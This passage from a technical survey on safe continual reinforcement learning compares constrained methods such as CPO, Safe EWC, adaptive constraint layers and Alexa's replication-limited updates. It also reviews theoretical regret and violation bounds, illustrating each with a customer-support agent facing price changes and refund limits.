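The forgetting score measures only reward, but the cost curves show that robots can forget limits too. CPO's cost jumped when the arm first moved from the faucet to the button, and again on the second visit to the button, even though the rule about the mug had never changed. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but rarely completed the tasks.

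No method solved the arm problem. Those that cut cost by half or more succeeded at most 14% of the time, while CPO kept its success rate but cut cost by only about 39%. An arm that barely moves will seldom tip a mug, so low cost in this test means little unless the arm also succeeds.

### A fixed penalty that beat the multipliers

Safe EWC, which uses a fixed penalty, had a lower cost than every multiplier method on the two running robots. This is some evidence for fixed penalties, but the comparison is indirect because the methods have different aims. A multiplier lets the agent incur cost up to the limit to earn more reward, while a fixed penalty keeps pushing cost down however low it already is. Comparing total cost therefore favours the fixed penalty, and the results don't show how often each method met a stated limit.

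Safe EWC's lead over CPO on HalfCheetah is also uncertain, because the gap in cost was 102.4, while Safe EWC's cost had a standard deviation of 452.4 across seeds and tasks. The Ant result is much firmer. Safe EWC's cost there was 312.4 ± 65.5, compared with 800.6 ± 83.1 for the PID multiplier, and their rewards were almost equal. A fixed penalty can therefore keep costs low through abrupt changes when its weight suits the task.

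The weight did suit HalfCheetah. The robot earns about one point per step for each metre per second of speed, and loses five points for each step above the limit. Breaking the limit would increase the reward only if the robot could run more than five metres per second faster than allowed. The arm is penalised for the mug's tilt in degrees, so the same weight subtracts 450 points at every step while a mug lies flat. Coursey and colleagues say that subtracting a penalty from the reward can reduce success on complex tasks. The units can't be the whole explanation, though, since both multiplier methods did even worse.

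The experiments don't show whether using EWC to remember old tasks helped the agent stay within its limits. Adding EWC to PPO left forgetting on HalfCheetah unchanged at 0.242, and also adding the cost penalty lowered it to 0.180. The study didn't include a run with the penalty but without EWC, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

Coursey and colleagues also tested moving the cost penalty from the reward to the training loss, and cost rose from 393.1 to 6,422.6. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other loss terms. However, every reported figure matches the one for EWC without a penalty to the last decimal, so the penalty probably had no effect at all. Recorded cost is constant with respect to the network's weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient.

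The second method, CF-EWC, protects a weight less if it was important for actions that broke the limit. This was meant to help the agent forget unsafe habits, but it didn't do so reliably. On Ant, its cost was 11,208.5, higher than with no limit. The method makes unsafe behaviour easier to forget but doesn't train the agent to replace it with safe behaviour.

This version of EWC also adds a new term for every task, which is a problem for an agent that never stops learning. After a year of weekly task changes, 52 terms would resist any large update, including both harmful ones and the cut from 37.5% to 25% slow answers that a price rise requires.

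### Forgetting as a constraint

None of the methods in those experiments directly enforces the definition's limits on earlier tasks. Gradient episodic memory, an influential method from 2017, does enforce a limit of this kind, but on performance. It stores examples from each earlier task and checks every proposed update against them. If an update would increase the loss on any stored set, the method replaces it with the nearest update that wouldn't, much as a projection shield replaces an unsafe action.

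*Primal Dual Continual Learning* (2023) gives each earlier task a limit on its loss and a multiplier. A large multiplier means that preserving performance on the earlier task makes performance on the new task much worse. The method uses the multipliers to decide how much of a limited memory each earlier task should get and which examples to store. It also requires the tasks to be similar, because otherwise no single model may be able to meet all the limits. The router that doesn't receive the price as an input is a simple example of this problem.

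*From Weights to Features* (2026) applies constraints to the internal features of a language model. One set limits how far features that mattered before may drift, and another requires features that matter for the new task to change by a minimum amount. The method adds a quadratic penalty on the multipliers so that they can be solved for exactly. For a violation g and a penalty aμ² on the multiplier μ, the best multiplier is g/(2a). Substituting this value gives g²/(4a), a fixed penalty on the squared violation that no longer contains the multiplier. Like the squared penalty on overspending, it allows some violation at any finite weight.

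For the support agent, an operator could store last winter's holiday returns and require each new version to resolve at least 88% of them. To protect customers from wrongful refusals, the operator would also need to store how each harmful case should have ended and set a separate limit on harm. Stored cases can also go out of date. If the refund rules change in spring, requiring the agent to answer as it did in winter forces it to keep applying the old rules.

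### Tightening a limit before the change

An operator who expects conditions to get worse can leave a margin, as the barrier method does. If the support agent had trained to a limit of $0.04 at the old price, it would have used 25% slow answers. After the price rose to $0.14, it would have spent exactly $0.05 without any update. Until the price rose, the margin would have lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

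*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a margin when a robot arm moves from simulation to the real world. The arm first trains in simulations with widely varying joints and sensor noise. It then adapts on real hardware, with EWC to preserve the general skill and a cost limit only a tenth as high. The stricter limit discourages risky experiments on the real arm. A tenth of the support agent's limit would be half a cent, less than even the fast path costs, so the right margin depends on what limit the agent can meet.

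Keeping a margin at all times is wasteful if conditions are usually good. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, proposes a layer called LILAC+ that adjusts the limits as conditions change. A detector estimates the current conditions and a predictor forecasts the next ones. The layer then adapts the limits in three ways:

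- It changes thresholds to suit the forecast. A car keeps a longer following distance if the forecast is for dense traffic.
- It compares how fast conditions are changing with the fastest change the agent has recently handled safely. If the ratio ρ is above 1, it tightens the thresholds.
- It divides the remaining safety budget into an allowance for the current step.

With a remaining budget B and N steps to go, the allowance is

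τ = (B/N) × 1 / (1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1)),

where R is the predicted risk, and α and β set how strongly the layer reacts.

Dividing the budget evenly can delay an action that uses a large part of it. In the earlier four-request session, the agent has $0.20 to spend and the slow path costs $0.10. With no added risk, the allowance is $0.05 for the first request, and after each fast answer it rises to $0.06, then $0.08, then $0.14. The agent can afford the slow path only on the last request, even if the first one needed it more.

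The main test was a simulated car merging onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed.

| Training | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. Adapting them removed two-thirds of the rest but reduced the reward by another 8%. Stricter fixed constraints might have achieved the same, but the study didn't test them. However, the adaptive car kept slightly less clearance than the car with fixed constraints (1,913 compared with 2,024), so it wasn't simply staying farther away from everything.

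Detection was easy because the detector read traffic conditions directly from the simulator. Tomashevskiy claims the safety properties only if detection and forecasts are accurate, the constraints are built correctly, changes are bounded, and at least one safe action exists at every step. A support agent can also read exact prices from its supplier's price list, but it can't detect a new kind of refund fraud that way, and its forecast will be least accurate when the fraud is unlike anything in its history.

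### A voice assistant that limits its own changes

*Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee and Lee, 2022), from Amazon's Alexa group, limits how much each update may change the policy that decides which skill, such as music or shopping, should handle a spoken request. The system learns from signals of customer satisfaction, and each new policy trains on data that the current one collected.

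The limit applies to replication, which measures how closely a new policy's choices match the current one's. It is 1 minus half the total absolute difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Experts set a range for each subject area. In one configuration, replication had to stay at 99% or more for shopping, home automation and notifications, between 90% and 97% for music, and between 80% and 95% for general knowledge. The upper limits for music and general knowledge force the system to try something new.

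One study compared three ways of weighting violations on about 40 million logged requests. The table shows how much each reduced violations compared with training that ignored the limits, averaged over subject areas.

| Limits | One fixed weight | Multipliers | Weights tuned during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% everywhere | 64% | 63% | 76% |
| Stricter for critical areas | 50% | 38% | 61% |
| The same, plus forced exploration | 28% | 62% | 78% |

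The fixed weight matched or beat the multipliers until the areas needed very different treatment. But these multipliers were a weak version because they could only rise. The third method makes a trial update, measures violations on a fresh batch of data, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It needed no search for settings, whereas Kachuee and Lee tried five fixed weights and nine multiplier settings for each set of limits. All the constrained methods took two to three times as much computing as unconstrained training.

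Each live test lasted a week and involved about six million customers, half of them in a control group. The version with tuned weights matched the production system's choices 99.11% of the time, against a target of 99%, and raised the reward by 0.19%. An earlier safeguard with the same target reached 98.13% and left the reward unchanged. In 2023, Kachuee and Lee reported that a large commercial assistant was using the method in production. This is the best evidence here that constrained learning can work in a live service.

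A limit on change doesn't limit harm, though, because the 1% of choices that differ could all be bad. Small permitted changes also add up, so after 50 updates the policy could differ from the original on half of all requests. An operator would need to compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version.

Limiting how fast an agent changes can even prolong a violation. At 99% replication, the support router may move only one percentage point of traffic per update. After the price rise, it needs 13 updates to cut slow answers from 37.5% to 25%. At 1,000 requests per update, it overspends by about $100 during that time. The operator should let the router move faster when doing so brings it back within another limit.

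### What no algorithm can promise

Better engineering can shorten these delays, but some of the loss is unavoidable. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proves that an agent can't always match the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight while also meeting a limit on its average cost. The paper's counterexample is a game with two actions and two conditions, which can easily be adapted to the support agent.

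Suppose the slow path costs $0.02 in cheap periods and $0.08 in expensive ones, and the fast path always costs $0.02. If half the requests arrive in each kind of period, the slow path averages $0.05. In hindsight, the agent could have used it for every request and resolved 90% of them. If the price stays at $0.08 forever, at most half the requests can take the slow path, and the agent resolves 80%.

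During an expensive period, the agent doesn't know which of these it is in. An opponent who sets the price can exploit that:

1. The opponent keeps the price at $0.08 until the agent's slow share over all requests so far is 75% or less.
2. It then sets the price to $0.02 for an equal number of requests, and starts again.

An agent that never cuts the slow path's share of requests to 75% spends at least $0.065 per request on average and breaks the limit. If it does cut back, the cheap period follows. By the end of that period, half of all requests have been cheap, so the agent could have used the slow path for every request and stayed within the limit. It has used the slow path for at most 87.5% of requests and has also resolved at most 87.5%, compared with the 90% achievable in hindsight.

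Mannor and colleagues also find the best result an agent can guarantee under a single limit. In this example, the guarantee falls on a straight line from 90%, if the price is always low, to 80%, if it is always high. With half the requests in each period, the agent can guarantee 85%. The proof requires a policy that meets the limit under all conditions, and one exists here because the fast path never costs more than $0.02. If that price could rise above $0.05, the agent would have no guarantee.

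The theorem is probably too pessimistic about cost limits, because a software supplier doesn't set its prices in response to one customer's router. It is more relevant to limits on harm, because people who try to trick a support agent into giving refunds watch how it behaves and change tactics when it becomes stricter or more lenient.

One standard way around the result is to compare the agent with a weaker benchmark. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses a fixed policy that must meet the budget over every window of K rounds, not only over the whole period. If an expensive period lasts at least K requests, that policy can use the slow path at most half the time and resolves 80%, which the agent may be able to match. The other standard way is to assume that conditions vary at random. *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (2017)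 treats each round's constraint as an independent draw from one distribution. Daily fluctuations in server load may roughly fit this assumption, but a permanent price rise does not.

### Guarantees that weaken as conditions drift

More recent results address conditions between fixed and hostile. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) studies repeated choices among a fixed set of actions. It bounds both the regret, which is the reward lost compared with a benchmark, and the total violation by about √T + C after T rounds. Slack in one round doesn't offset violations in another. C is the sum, over all rounds, of how far the actual constraints were from a single fixed set of constraints, so rewards can change freely without increasing it. This version of the bound requires the operator to know C. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary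 Rewards and Constraints* (2024) gives a regret bound of the same form for tasks with several steps, and its algorithm can be run without knowing C.

How much such a bound guarantees depends on the kind of change. Suppose the support agent handles a million requests, and the slow path costs four cents extra for 10,000 of them. C is then $400, which is negligible over a million requests. If the price instead rises by four cents halfway through and stays there, C is $20,000, or two cents per request, and a longer run with the same halfway increase has the same average. The bound then allows average spending of about $0.07, ignoring constants, so it no longer guarantees that the agent stays within the $0.05 limit.

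Other papers add up the changes from one round to the next and call the total the variation budget. A permanent rise of four cents counts as one change of four cents. This measure suits an agent that can adjust and carry on. These papers usually compare the agent with the best policy for each period instead of a single policy for all periods. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) gives bounds of this type, with a setting that can lower regret by allowing more violation, or the reverse.

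Nobody knows in advance how much conditions will change, so *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) tries several estimates. Its algorithm uses one estimate for each block of episodes and learns which works best. The paper proves that the expected violation is zero over a sufficiently long run, but this is a net figure, so episodes that stay below the limit can offset ones that exceed it.

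A harm limit can't let slack at one time offset a violation at another, but such offsetting is harder to rule out when conditions can change arbitrarily. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) shows this for a single algorithm. If the constraints are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the average violation shrinks towards zero even when slack isn't subtracted from it. If an opponent chooses the constraints, this is guaranteed only for the net violation, after slack is subtracted, and the reward is compared with a fraction of the best possible. An operator who expects attackers to adapt therefore can't rely on these bounds for a harm limit, and needs a shield or human review for the actions that matter most.

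### Learning a limit without breaking it

In the cases so far, the agent could see its costs, at least after acting. Sometimes it doesn't know in advance which actions break the limit, and it isn't allowed to find out by breaking it. Sridharan and Yoo (2025), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, give an algorithm for this case that, with high probability, takes a safe action in every round.

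The program keeps two sets of actions. The first contains every action that could be safe given the evidence so far, and the second contains only those that are safe under every remaining explanation of the evidence. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action from the first set, and the program converts it into one from the second, choosing the conversion to balance current performance against learning more about the limit.

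Suppose the risk from a refund is proportional to its size, but the support agent doesn't know the rate. It starts out knowing that refunds up to $50 are safe. After some experience, the evidence shows that the true threshold is between $80 and $125. If the learning algorithm proposes $120, the program scales it down to $80, the largest refund that is certainly safe. Each result narrows the range, so the agent can gradually pay larger refunds. For linear limits like this one, regret grows only as √T.

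The starting set has to be informative as well as safe. If the only refund known to be safe is zero, the agent pays nothing, observes no risk, and never learns that $50 would have been fine. Sridharan and Yoo prove that in such cases no algorithm can both stay safe in every round and approach the best safe performance. This obstacle disappears if the operator accepts some harm during learning and asks only that violations stay small over the long run, because the agent can then try actions that might be safe.

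The algorithm also needs feedback on safety after every action, and a family of possible limits that includes the true one. For a live service, its most important assumption is that the limit doesn't change. If a new fraud scheme lowers the safe refund from $100 to $60, the agent will keep paying $80, because all its old evidence showed that $80 was safe. The operator then has to notice the change, discard the older evidence, and return the agent to refunds of $50 or less, provided those are still safe.
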